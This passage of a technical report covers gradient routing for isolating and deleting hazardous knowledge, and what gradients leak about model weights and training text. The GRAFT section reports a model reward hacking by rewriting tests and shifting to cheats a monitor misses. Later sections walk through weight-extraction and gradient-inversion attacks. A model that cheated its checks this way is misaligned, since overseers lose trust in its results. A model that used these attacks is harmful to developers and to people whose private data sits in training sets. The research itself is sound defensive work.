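4. After training, delete the region or restrict who can use it.

Suppose a model has two inputs and four weights, all starting at 0. Its prediction is (w₁ + w₃) × the first input + (w₂ + w₄) × the second input. The developer reserves w₃ and w₄ for biology. One batch contains a general example with inputs 2 and −1 and a biology example with inputs 1 and 2, both with a target of 5. In this version, the developer also keeps general examples from updating the reserved weights.

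| | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | w₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General example's gradient | −20 | 10 | −20 | 10 |
| After masking | −20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Biology example's gradient | −10 | −20 | −10 | −20 |
| After masking | 0 | 0 | −10 | −20 |
| Average of the masked gradients | −10 | 5 | −5 | −10 |
| New weights (learning rate 0.2) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

The model now predicts 5 for both examples. If the developer deletes w₃ and w₄, it still predicts 5 for the general example but 0 for the biology example.

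Without the masks, the average gradient would be (−15, −5, −15, −5) and the new weights would be 3, 1, 3 and 1. Deleting w₃ and w₄ would then leave a model that still gets the biology example right. Masking the average wouldn't prevent this, because each −15 already mixes the two examples.

The example also suggests why routing might tolerate missing labels. Suppose the same biology example appears again without a label. The model already predicts 5, so the loss and all the gradients are 0, and w₁ and w₂ don't change. The reserved weights have already absorbed the information in the example, though in a real model this absorption is only partial.

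### The first experiments

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Gradient Routing*. They first tried it on a small network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then redraws them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the 32 numbers and 5 to 9 to the other. A separate decoder that received only the second half could redraw 5 to 9 but drew nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

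Next, they trained a language model with 303 million weights and routed a single token, "California", to one of the numbers that each layer passes to the next. After training, the tokens most closely tied to that number also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the researchers hadn't routed. Increasing that number made the model write about California.

For the first removal test, the researchers trained a model with 28 million weights on children's stories and tried to remove what it learned from the fifth of the stories that mentioned forests or trees. They added extra neurons, routed selected tokens from the forest stories to those neurons, deleted the neurons after training, and briefly fine-tuned the model on the other stories to repair the damage. When some of the forest stories had no label, routing removed more than filtering did, even after the researchers retrained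 the models on 64 forest stories. When every story had the correct label, filtering was the most resistant to retraining. Routing also made the model worse on the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed.

The larger removal test used a model with 700 million weights. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons did heavy damage, raising the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on web text for 32 steps and tried to restore the biology by training it on two of the biology texts for 20 steps. At the best point in that retraining, the loss was still 0.182 above its original level on biology, which made the typical biology token about 17 percent less probable than before, compared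 with 0.032 above on web text. With the 20 routed tokens left out of the measurement, the increase on biology was still 0.171, so the model had lost more than those words. But a 17 percent drop is far from removing a dangerous ability, and the test did not compare routing with filtering.

The last experiment was about reinforcement learning when a supervisor can check only some of the results. An agent moved around a grid of 25 squares and was supposed to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. In most episodes the reward was the same for reaching either one, and the agent could tell which episodes these were. Its network had two parts, or experts, one for the diamond and one for the ghost. When the supervisor could see the outcome, the researchers updated only the expert for the square the agent reached. In all other episodes, they updated the whole network. After training, they used only the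 diamond expert.

With 5 percent of squares supervised, this agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much supervision. An agent trained in the ordinary way learned to avoid ghosts when the supervisor could see them and to walk to nearby ghosts otherwise. The grid is a very simple setting, and the approach only works if the agent still behaves sensibly after losing one of its experts.

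### Masking weights instead of activations

Cloud and colleagues masked the gradients of activations. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) masks the gradients of the weights themselves, a variant called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). SGTM computes every gradient normally and then zeroes only those for the protected weights. The two-weight chain from the start, which predicted v × (w × input), shows the difference. Its gradients were −36 for v and −18 for w. Setting the gradient at the middle value, w × input, to zero also zeroes the gradients for w and any earlier layers that feed into it, but v still gets its full −36. Activation masking can therefore disrupt learning in weights the developer wanted to train while letting the labeled data update weights that should be off limits.

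SGTM also switches off the reserved region when the model trains on text clearly unrelated to the target knowledge, so the rest of the network learns to work without that region. Training on text with an uncertain label updates all the weights.

To test how well SGTM tolerates missing labels, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1 percent of the unlabeled text had leaked into the remaining weights, compared with all of it under filtering. The leak was smaller in larger models, over a range of 8 to 64 million weights.

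They then trained a model with 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to remove the model's knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7 percent of the text. The reserved region was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. They compared SGTM with a weak filter that removed biology articles and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

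The table expresses each method's effect as lost training computation. A loss of 5 percent means an ordinary model would have reached the same result with 5 percent less computation. The last column shows how much biology text it took to bring the model back to the ordinary model's level.

| Method | General topics | Related sciences | Biology | Biology tokens to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 5–6% | 38% | 99% | 92 million |
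| Weak filter | −10% | 7% | 95% | 85 million |
| Strict filter | −15% | 67% | 96% | 92 million |
| RMU | – | – | – | 13 million |

RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) is a widely used unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's activations on the unwanted texts. Undoing it took about a tenth as much biology text as the original training data contained. Undoing SGTM took about two-thirds of the original amount, which is close to teaching the subject from scratch.

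SGTM was therefore about as hard to reverse as filtering, and it preserved more knowledge of related sciences than the strict filter. But it made the model slightly worse on general topics, while the filters made it better because the freed computation was used to train on other articles. Neither approach stops a user from pasting the missing biology information into a prompt.

Strong isolation also conflicts with the idea of giving trusted users the full model. Even before deletion, the SGTM model was poor at biology, as if it had lost 85 percent of its training. A version with looser masks and a larger region reduced this loss to 30 percent, and deleting the region then raised it to 88 percent.

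### Several removable modules

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) used routing to get several versions of a model from one training run. The method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for every restricted subject. Text on a restricted subject always updates that subject's modules but updates the shared weights only part of the time. The developer can then switch on any combination of modules for a given customer.

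The test of GRAM used a model with 800 million weights and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. With complete labels, GRAM did as well as training a separate filtered model for each subject, which took five times as much computation. A simpler method, which trains a base model without the restricted subjects and then a small adapter for each one, did about as well.

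GRAM did better than filtering and adapters when half of the data had no labels. With its modules off, the model performed on the restricted subjects like an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through training, compared with 85 percent for both filtering and adapters. GRAM also worked better than adapters when several modules were switched on at once, because combining adapters generally made each one less effective.

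### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

All of these methods require training a model from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, start from a finished mixture-of-experts model instead. In such a model, each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for every token. Their method, REX, works as follows:

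1. Find the eight experts in each layer that hazardous text uses most, relative to general text, and add copies of them. Scale down the originals.
2. Continue training. Hazardous text updates only the new experts, and general text updates only the old ones, with the new ones switched off. Extra loss terms teach the router to send hazardous text to the new experts.
3. Delete the new experts and apply a light round of RMU to what remains.

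They tested REX on three open models, each with at least 26 billion weights. They used WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge on which guessing scores 25 percent. The table shows biology scores for Qwen3.5-35B before and after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions.

| Version | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 84.0% |
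| RMU only | 41.6% | 78.8% |
| REX | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| REX, with the new experts attached during fine-tuning and then deleted | 32.4% | 42.8% |

Deleting the experts without the RMU step left a score of 62.9 percent, so the original weights still held much of the knowledge. But the deleted experts held a great deal of it too, since putting them back after the RMU step raised the score from 32.4 to 80.8 percent. REX also lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 82.4 to 77.2 percent, mostly because the model did worse on biology and health questions.

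The 63.0 percent result is a better guide to what would happen after release than the 42.8 percent result Jin and colleagues emphasize. Only a developer can get 42.8 percent, because it requires having the new experts during fine-tuning, and the public model doesn't include them. Across the three models, the post-release figure ranged from 55.7 to 64.6 percent. The fine-tuning data also excluded life sciences, so the test doesn't show how quickly someone with biology texts could deliberately restore the knowledge.

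### Routing during fine-tuning

Routing can also isolate bad habits that a model picks up after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model may learn to cheat, for example by rewriting the test that grades its code. Developers can lower the reward when a monitor detects cheating, but this can teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the monitor to choose which weights to update, without changing the reward. Its method, GRAFT, freezes the original model and adds two adapters, one to keep and one to delete after training. Answers that the monitor flags update only the adapter that will be deleted, and all other answers update both. The adapter that will be kept also trains alone on separate exercises where cheating is impossible.

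The researchers tested GRAFT on Qwen3-8B with arithmetic puzzles that the model could cheat on in three ways. The monitor detected only one cheat, which replaced the test with one that always passes. Penalizing that cheat eliminated it, but the model then cheated in another way on about 26 percent of puzzles. With GRAFT, the model used the detectable cheat on up to 38 percent of puzzles during training, and deleting the adapter reduced all cheating to nearly zero. The share of puzzles the model solved honestly was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When the researchers updated both adapters on every answer and then deleted one, the model still cheated on about 22 percent of puzzles.

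Ward and colleagues chose settings where penalties were known to fail, so the results don't show how often GRAFT would be better in practice. GRAFT can also delete useful skills, because honest answers update both adapters. If the model starts cheating on every attempt, it has no honest answers left to learn from.

### Labels, overlapping knowledge and scale

A developer with good labels could just filter the data, so the case for routing depends on how it handles bad labels. Cloud and colleagues argue that absorption lets a small set of labels capture related data. The tests with missing labels support this, and Shilov and colleagues also found that unlabeled Spanish text mostly updated the weights reserved for Spanish. However, those tests removed labels at random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text. GRAFT's monitor did have such a blind spot, but absorption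 may not explain GRAFT's success. Ward and colleagues found only weak evidence of absorption, and in the puzzle experiment the undetectable cheats never became common, probably because the detectable one already earned the reward.

Another difficulty is that dangerous and useful knowledge overlap. Much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing dangerous knowledge may unavoidably harm useful knowledge, but argue that routing can target a narrower set of abilities than filtering can. The Wikipedia results fit this argument, since SGTM removed slightly more biology than the strict filter did and kept more of the related sciences.

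Routing may also reduce the overlap inside the model. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six models on Wikipedia, varying the share of training steps that used SGTM from none to all. They then applied three ordinary unlearning methods to each model instead of deleting the reserved region. With two of the methods, the models with the best-separated knowledge lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the ordinary model for the same amount of forgotten biology. With the third, the benefit was small. Routing helps when a model stores two subjects together unnecessarily, but not when one subject depends on the other.

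The early experiments also used very small models. Shilov and colleagues describe theirs as a proof of concept. Roland and colleagues have since trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights and found that GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, although they trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes. Filtering removed restricted subjects more thoroughly as models grew. The largest routing experiments, with REX and GRAFT, started from finished models with about 30 billion weights. None of these experiments shows that routing works when pretraining a frontier model. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether later training to follow instructions would weaken the separation, and they expect building GRAM into a production system to take significant effort.

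### Seeing gradients and changing them

In the four-weight example, a researcher who could read all eight gradients but not mask them would still end up with the weights 3, 1, 3 and 1. But a researcher could use routing without seeing any gradients, by sending labels and rules to the company's servers, which would apply the masks.

GRAFT shows what a fine-tuning service would have to offer, because it trains only adapters:

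- **Labels for each example.** For reinforcement learning, the customer would also need to run a monitor on each answer during training.
- **At least two adapters.** The customer would set which of them each label updates, and the service would apply this rule before it averages the gradients.
- **Switches for each adapter.** The customer would need to turn adapters on and off during training and when querying the finished model.
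- **A compatible optimizer.** Standard optimizers divide each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, which can partly cancel the effect of the masks. Ward and colleagues avoided this by measuring the size before masking.

The fine-tuning services from OpenAI and Google described earlier don't document any such controls.

Finer masks need more engineering. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) continued the pretraining of open models with up to 7 billion weights and confined the personal details of invented people to randomly chosen weights. The researchers split the people into six groups and gave each group its own 5 percent of the maskable weights. The software had to compute every gradient and then apply the right mask to each example. Storing the masks separately would have taken too much memory, so the researchers packed them into one 32-bit number per weight,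 which has room for 32 masks. This worked with standard methods for spreading training across many GPUs, so a company could probably support it.

A customer can also approximate routing without masks. The customer trains one adapter on the flagged examples, freezes it, trains a second adapter on everything else with both switched on, and then deletes the first. The service would only need to let customers combine adapters. GRAFT did better than this method in a test on a 32-billion-weight model, but the researchers trained only one model with each method.

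Fine-tuning with routed adapters can isolate only what the model learns during fine-tuning, because what it learned in pretraining stays in the original weights. To route that earlier knowledge, the developer has to label the pretraining data, reserve a region of the weights before training starts and apply the masks throughout the run. An outsider who later wants to isolate a different subject would need the developer to train the model again. REX avoids this, but it retrains all the experts the router can choose from, so on a closed model the developer would have to run it.

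Outsiders can still contribute to routing in pretraining by helping to label the data. If the company lets them fine-tune the model with the region removed, they can also test the result by measuring how fast the knowledge returns.

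## What gradients reveal about the weights and the training data

De facto white-box access, where a researcher can run any analysis but can't copy the model, only works if the results don't reveal the weights. This is hard to ensure with gradients because they are products of weights and activations. How much an outsider could extract depends on which losses they can choose, which gradients they see, and how many.

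### A loss that returns the weights

The plainest leak takes one query. Suppose the company accepts any loss, including one that depends directly on the weights, and a researcher chooses half the sum of the squared weights. The rate at which w²/2 changes with w is w, so the gradient is a complete list of the weights. For a model with weights 2 and 1, the loss is 2.5 and the gradient is (2, 1). (This derivation is the author's own, as are the small worked examples below.)

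Compressing the gradient into randomly signed sums of its entries doesn't prevent this leak. If the loss is half the square of a single weight, the gradient equals that weight in one entry and zero in all the others, so every sum is the weight with a plus or minus sign. The company therefore has to check that a custom loss depends only on the model's outputs.

### Reading a linear layer from its gradients

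Losses on outputs leak weights less directly. Take a layer that multiplies two inputs by the matrix W = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and adds a constant, called a bias, to each output. The error signal is the rate at which the loss changes with each of the layer's outputs. For a single token, the backward pass gives three results:

- The gradient for W is the error signal times the layer's input.
- The gradient for the biases is the error signal itself.
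- The signal passed down to the layer below is the transposed W times the error signal. In other words, it is the sum of the rows of W, each multiplied by its own entry in the error signal.

With an input of (5, 6), two error signals are enough to recover the whole matrix:

| Error signal | Gradient for W | Gradient for the biases | Signal passed down |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | [[5, 6], [0, 0]] | (1, 0) | (1, 2) |
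| (0, 1) | [[0, 0], [5, 6]] | (0, 1) | (3, 4) |

The signals passed down are the two rows of W. If this is the model's last layer, a user can get the error signal (1, 0) by choosing the first output as the loss. The error signals (1, 1) and (1, 2) also work. They return (4, 6) and (7, 10), and subtracting the first result from the second gives the second row of W. Recovering the weights of a layer with 1,000 outputs this way takes 1,000 error signals, none of which is a linear combination of the others.

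The user also has to see the signal passed down. For the lowest layer, this signal is the input gradient. For higher layers, it appears in the bias gradients of the layer below, if that layer has biases. Parameter gradients can also help recover the weights without this signal. Dividing the gradient for W by the gradient for the biases gives the layer's input, here (5, 6), and someone who knows a layer's inputs and outputs on enough prompts can solve for its weights.

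A language model's last layer is especially exposed. For the usual loss, the error signal there is the model's probability for each token, minus 1 for the token that actually came next. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the second token was correct, the signal is (0.5, −0.7, 0.2). A user who sees the probabilities can divide the last layer's gradient by this signal to get the hidden state, the list of activations entering that layer. With the probabilities for enough independent hidden states to match the model's width, and the hidden states themselves, the user could solve for the layer's weights, except for a constant vector added to every row, which doesn't affect the probabilities.

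### What complicates this in a transformer

The calculation assumes one token, a known error signal, no nonlinear functions and exact arithmetic. Transformers violate all of these assumptions to some degree.

With several tokens, the gradient for W is a sum over tokens, and a single division no longer separates the tokens' contributions. The user can send a one-token prompt, but then all attention goes to that token, so the weights that decide where attention goes don't affect the output and their gradients are zero.

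Nonlinear functions multiply the error signal by their slope. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a slope of 0 or 1. A neuron that is switched off therefore passes no signal down, and the user has to find a prompt that switches it on. Smooth functions have a slope that varies with the activation, so the user would have to estimate it along with the weights. In the middle of the model, the user also can't choose the error signal, because it depends on all the layers above. The user would probably have to work down from the top layer, and estimation errors in each layer would carry into the next.

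Outputs and input gradients can't reveal the exact value of every weight. For example, doubling the weights that enter a ReLU neuron and halving those that leave it doesn't change what the model computes, so both versions have the same outputs and input gradients. This gives the company little protection, since a copy with rescaled weights works equally well. Parameter gradients do differ between the two versions, because doubling the incoming weights halves their gradients.

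Rounding matters most when error signals are similar. For W, the signals (1, 1) and (1, 1.01) return (4, 6) and (4.03, 6.04), which differ by a hundredth of the second row. If the company rounds to one decimal place, both results become (4, 6), and the second row appears to be (0, 0).

### Copying small networks from input gradients

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) studied what a company would reveal about its model by explaining the model's decisions with input gradients. For a linear model, one input gradient is the complete list of weights. The paper also proved that an attacker can copy a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons if no neuron's weights are a linear combination of the others'.

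Their method relies on the gradient staying constant until a neuron switches on or off. Suppose a network adds max(0, a + 2b) and max(0, 3a − b) for inputs a and b. At (1, 1) both neurons are on and the gradient is (4, 1). At (1, 4) the second neuron is off and the gradient is (1, 2). The difference, (3, −1), gives the second neuron's weights. The attacker searches along a random line for each point where the gradient changes, subtracts the gradients on either side, and then uses the network's outputs to work out the signs. For h neurons this takes about h log h queries, however many inputs the network has. With outputs alone, the number of queries also grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

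For other networks, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match the original's outputs and gradients. The table shows how many queries this took.

| Network | With gradients | With outputs only |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, handwritten digits | 1 | 784 |
| Convolutional, handwritten digits | 10 | 1,000 |
| Convolutional, small photographs | 100 | 10,000 |

For two deeper image networks, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. A gradient also contains far more numbers than an output. The gradient for a digit image has at least 784, so ten gradients contain at least 7,840. The test was whether the copy classified images as accurately as the original, which doesn't require recovering the original's weights.

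The attack also worked without realistic images. When the researchers sent random noise, the copy of the convolutional digit network reached 84 percent accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 71 percent after 10,000 output queries. Smoothing the gradients by averaging them over slightly altered inputs gave almost no protection.

### How vocabulary gradients reveal a model's width

GCG, the prompt search described earlier, uses the input gradient to estimate how the loss would change if each token in the vocabulary replaced the current one. Each estimate is the dot product of the new token's embedding and the input gradient, plus a constant that depends on the current token. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a width of 2, meaning that each embedding has two numbers. The last three columns of the table show the estimates for three input gradients.

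| Token | Embedding | Gradient (1, 2) | Gradient (3, 1) | Gradient (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| blue | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| green | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| black | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The column for (2, −1) equals the column for (3, 1) minus the column for (1, 2). Any further column would also be a combination of the last two, because an input gradient has only two numbers. A user who never sees the embeddings can therefore find the width, 2, by counting the independent columns. The columns also determine the table of embeddings, up to an unknown mixing of its two dimensions.

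This derivation is the author's own, but it applies directly to real models. To find a width of 8,192, a user needs slightly more than 8,192 lists of estimates. A GCG search with 800 steps and 20 token positions computes 16,000 lists, so returning the lists from a single search could reveal the width. If the company returns the gradient of each embedding instead, the user can find the width by counting the gradient's entries.

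### Recovering a production model's last layer

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues applied the same reasoning to outputs instead of gradients in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). The last layer of a language model turns a hidden state into one score per token. In a version of Llama with 65 billion weights, the hidden state has 8,192 dimensions (the model's width) and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so every list of 32,000 scores lies in the same space of 8,192 dimensions. Someone who collects more lists than the model's width can compute the width and, again up to an unknown mixing of dimensions, the last layer's matrix.

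OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers raise or lower the scores of up to 300 tokens. Carlini and colleagues raised the scores of four tokens at a time until they appeared in the top five alongside a reference token. After correcting for the amount they had added, they used the gaps between the log-probabilities to calculate the gaps between the original scores. They repeated this across the vocabulary and for many prompts.

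| Model | Width | Finding the width | Recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million queries, $1 | under 20 million queries, $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million queries, $2 | under 40 million queries, $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | under 40 million queries, $200 | under 400 million queries, $2,000 (estimates) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | under 40 million queries, $800 | under 400 million queries, $8,000 (estimates) |

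OpenAI approved the experiment in advance, confirmed that the widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models. The researchers didn't extract the GPT-3.5 matrices, and they deleted the data from the attack. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. As one defense, Carlini and colleagues suggested preventing customers from adjusting scores and viewing log-probabilities in the same query, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. Hiding the log-probabilities entirely wouldn't stop it, because an attacker can adjust the scores until the most likely token changes, which took 3.7 queries per score in their best version.

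The stolen layer is a small part of a model and would make up about 0.4 percent of the 65-billion-weight Llama. Carlini and colleagues saw "no obvious methodology" for stealing more than one layer and no immediate practical consequences of learning that layer.

They also explained why earlier attacks on small networks don't work on production language models. Those attacks estimate gradients by changing the input slightly, which is impractical when the input has to be tokens. The attacks also can't handle attention or normalization, and production models are far larger and return outputs with limited precision. Gradient access would remove the first of these obstacles, because the company would supply the gradients that an attacker otherwise has to estimate.

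### Extracting transformer blocks

In 2026, several groups showed how to recover the parts of a transformer that earlier attacks couldn't. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) proved in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* that an attacker can recover a single attention head from its outputs. When the input is a single vector, attention has no effect, so the output depends only on the weights that carry content forward. With two vectors, the attacker can calculate from the output how attention was split between them, and each query gives one linear equation for the remaining weights. Recovering a head of width d takes about d² queries. When several heads work in parallel, different weights can produce the same outputs, so the attacker can't identify the original weights without further assumptions.

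*Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) tests a weight-extraction attack on trained models with four blocks and a width of 64. The attack used 8,193 queries to recover the directions of the weights in the first half of a feed-forward layer.

In the largest extraction, from December 2026, Zheng, Chen and Dong recovered a complete transformer block with up to 1,049,088 weights, including attention, normalization and the feed-forward layer (*Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*). They recovered the combined matrices that determine the block's behavior, since the separate ones have no unique values. At the largest size, they needed 0.26 to 0.47 queries per weight, or roughly 200,000 to 500,000 queries. On new inputs, the copy's outputs differed from the original's by at most 0.11 percent when the block used FP16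 and 0.82 percent when it used BF16, both common 16-bit formats.

Their attacker could send any vectors and see the block's whole output for the last token, which is much better access than an API customer has. The blocks were also synthetic. Zheng and colleagues cite work from November 2026 that recovers several layers at once, but only in small synthetic models and with very precise arithmetic.

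Nobody appears to have recovered a full, trained language model of any practical size from its outputs or gradients. A model with 100 billion weights is about 100,000 times as large as the biggest block in these experiments, and an attacker would also have to separate dozens of stacked blocks. But none of the three attacks had access to the target's gradients. With gradients, an attacker would not need to estimate slopes from tiny differences between outputs, and much of the harm from rounding occurs in those estimates. The lack of a demonstrated attack is therefore weak evidence that returning exact gradients would be safe. Attacks may also improve quickly, since Zheng and colleagues disclose that AI contributed substantially to their paper.

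### Recovering private text from its gradient

A gradient also contains information about the text used to compute it. This matters for attribution, where the company computes gradients on training documents that may contain personal or licensed material. It isn't a concern when researchers submit their own text.

The one-weight model from the start shows the problem. With an input of 3 and a target of 9, the weight's gradient was −18. If the model also has a bias of 0, the bias gradient is −6. Dividing −18 by −6 gives the input, 3. Anyone who knows the weight can then calculate the prediction, 6. The bias gradient is twice the difference between the prediction and the target, so the prediction is 3 too low and the target must be 9.

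Most research on this leak, known as gradient inversion, concerns federated learning, in which organizations such as hospitals train a shared model by exchanging gradients instead of records. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, showed that the gradients can expose the records. Their attack works as follows:

1. Start with a random input and a random label.
2. Compute the gradient they produce in the shared model.
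3. Measure how far this gradient is from the one the victim sent.
4. Adjust the input and label to reduce the distance, and repeat.

The recovered images were almost identical to the originals. For BERT, an early language model, the attack searched over embeddings and then picked the nearest tokens. It recovered sentences from a conference website almost word for word within 30 steps. But it worked only for images of up to 64 by 64 pixels and batches of up to eight.

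Later attacks on text use the structure of the gradient instead of adjusting a guess. *DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that the gradient of a layer's weights is built from combinations of the layer's inputs. If a batch has fewer tokens than the model's width, the tokens' embeddings fill only part of the space, and the gradient shows which part. Suppose the width is 3 and the private text has two tokens, with embeddings (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). In every combination of these, the third number is the sum of the first two. This isn't true of a token with the embedding (1, 1, 0), so that token can't be in the text.

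DAGER checks every token in the vocabulary against the first attention layer's gradient to find which ones could have been in the batch. It then uses the second layer's gradient to rebuild each sentence from those tokens, one token at a time. DAGER recovered batches of 128 short texts almost perfectly from the gradients of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. It failed almost completely on batches of 64 film-review sentences with GPT-2, because the batches contained too many tokens for a much narrower model. Larger models are usually wider, so their gradients tend to leak more text.

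*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) extended the attack to larger mixtures. It assembles candidate sentences from likely tokens, computes each candidate's gradient, and picks the small set whose gradients best add up to the observed one. On batches of 16 long film reviews, using the 6-billion-weight model GPT-J, it scored 76.4 out of 100 for overlap with the original text, compared with 31.6 for DAGER. It still recovered meaningful text from batches of 128. The per-example gradients used in attribution are an easier target, because each comes from a single document.

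These attacks assume that the attacker has the weights, as *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) points out. An outsider studying a closed model doesn't, but some of the leak remains. Zhu and colleagues note that the embedding layer has nonzero gradients only for words that occur in the text, so these gradients reveal which words a document used. (If the model reuses its embeddings in the last layer, every token gets a gradient and this shortcut fails.)

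An outsider might also be able to run DAGER's token test without the weights. They could submit each token in the vocabulary as a separate one-token text and learn the direction of its embedding from the gradient of the first attention layer's value weights, which carry content forward. They could then test those directions against a private document's gradient. This extension is the author's own, and it would need full-size gradients and about 100,000 queries.

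### What projection protects

Random projection, the compression method used to search training corpora, limits how fast weights can leak. If the company returns only 65,536 numbers per gradient, copying a trillion independent weights would take at least 15 million gradients. This minimum is the author's own calculation and applies only to a complete copy. By the same calculation, copying the last layer of the 65-billion-weight Llama, which has about 262 million weights, would take at least 4,000 gradients.

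Projection also makes private text harder to recover. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) points out that it is usually hard to reconstruct a list of numbers from a compressed version without knowing more about the list or how it was compressed. In *Matrix Sketching for Secure Collaborative Machine Learning* (2019), compression completely defeated the attack by Zhu and colleagues. But that design compresses each layer's inputs during training, so the result may not apply to a gradient compressed afterward.

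How much a compressed gradient reveals also depends on the type of projection. LoGra compresses a layer's inputs and error signals separately, which preserves the structure that DAGER uses. If LoGra reduced each to 32 numbers, someone who knew the projection could in principle still run the token test on a text with fewer than 32 tokens. The test would fail on a typical passage of 512 tokens, because the tokens would fill the whole compressed space.

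A projection used for attribution cannot prevent people from checking guesses about the training data, because it is designed to preserve comparisons between gradients. If an outsider guesses a training document exactly and submits it, its compressed gradient will match the stored one. With 65,536 random sums, the similarity would be 1 for a correct guess and typically within about 0.004 of 0 for an unrelated text. The outsider could then confirm that a particular email or medical note was in the training data.

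Returning only attribution scores slows the leak but doesn't stop it. In the earlier example, document B had the gradient (1, 2), and its dot product with the answer's gradient, (2, 1), gave a score of 4. A second answer with the gradient (1, 1) would give a score of 3. An outsider who knows both answers' gradients can use the two scores to solve for (1, 2). For a compressed gradient with 65,536 numbers, they would need scores for 65,536 answers with linearly independent gradients.

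### Noise, rounding and query limits

Zhu and colleagues also tested how much they had to degrade a gradient to stop their attack. The table shows whether the recovered images were recognizable and how accurate an image classifier was when trained with the degraded gradients.

| Change to the gradients | Images recognizable | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 76.3% |
| 16-bit rounding | Yes | 76.1% |
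| Gaussian noise, variance 0.0001 | Yes | 75.6% |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.001 | Yes | 73.3% |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.01 | No | 45.3% |
| 8-bit rounding | No | 53.7% |

Stronger attacks have since overcome some of these defenses. Zhu and colleagues stopped their own attack by setting the smallest 20 percent or more of the gradient's entries to zero, but *Combining Stochastic Defenses to Resist Gradient Inversion* (2022) reports that this barely helps unless it removes most of the gradient. *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) uses an image generator to reconstruct pictures from noisy gradients and concludes that simple noise isn't enough protection.

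Text may be easier to protect with noise. When Li and Li added noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to GPT-2's gradients, their attack scored 78.1 out of 100 for matching words, but raising the standard deviation to 0.0005 cut the score to 9.6. They tested only single short texts, and the attack wasn't designed to cope with noise.

*CENSOR* (2025) notes that differential privacy, which adds noise and limits each example's contribution, gives a worst-case guarantee. But it does this by hiding how much any one example changed the result, which is what attribution tries to measure. A company could apply differential privacy to statistics averaged over many documents, such as the curvature matrices, with much less interference with attribution.

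The accuracy figures in the table are for training, and research may tolerate more noise. GCG worked about as well with roughly predicted gradients as with true ones, so a company could probably degrade the gradients it returns for token searches without making them much less useful. Attacks on embeddings, however, need accurate gradients. Repeating a query should return the same noise, because averaging 100 copies with independent noise would reduce the noise tenfold.

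Ordinary 16-bit rounding protects very little. DAGER recovered more than 99 percent of the text from 16-bit versions of Llama with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and Zheng and colleagues extracted blocks that computed in 16 bits.

Query limits are useful mainly against copying the whole model. Anyone allowed to run a GCG search that returns gradients can still learn the model's width, and one full gradient may be enough to recover a private document. Carlini and colleagues warn that limits also require the company to track queries across accounts, because an attacker can open several.

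A company should compare these risks with the risk it already takes by selling a model's outputs. Buyers can train another model to imitate those outputs, a practice called distillation. Carlini and colleagues left open whether stealing weights is a greater threat than distillation.

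## Giving researchers gradients while keeping the weights

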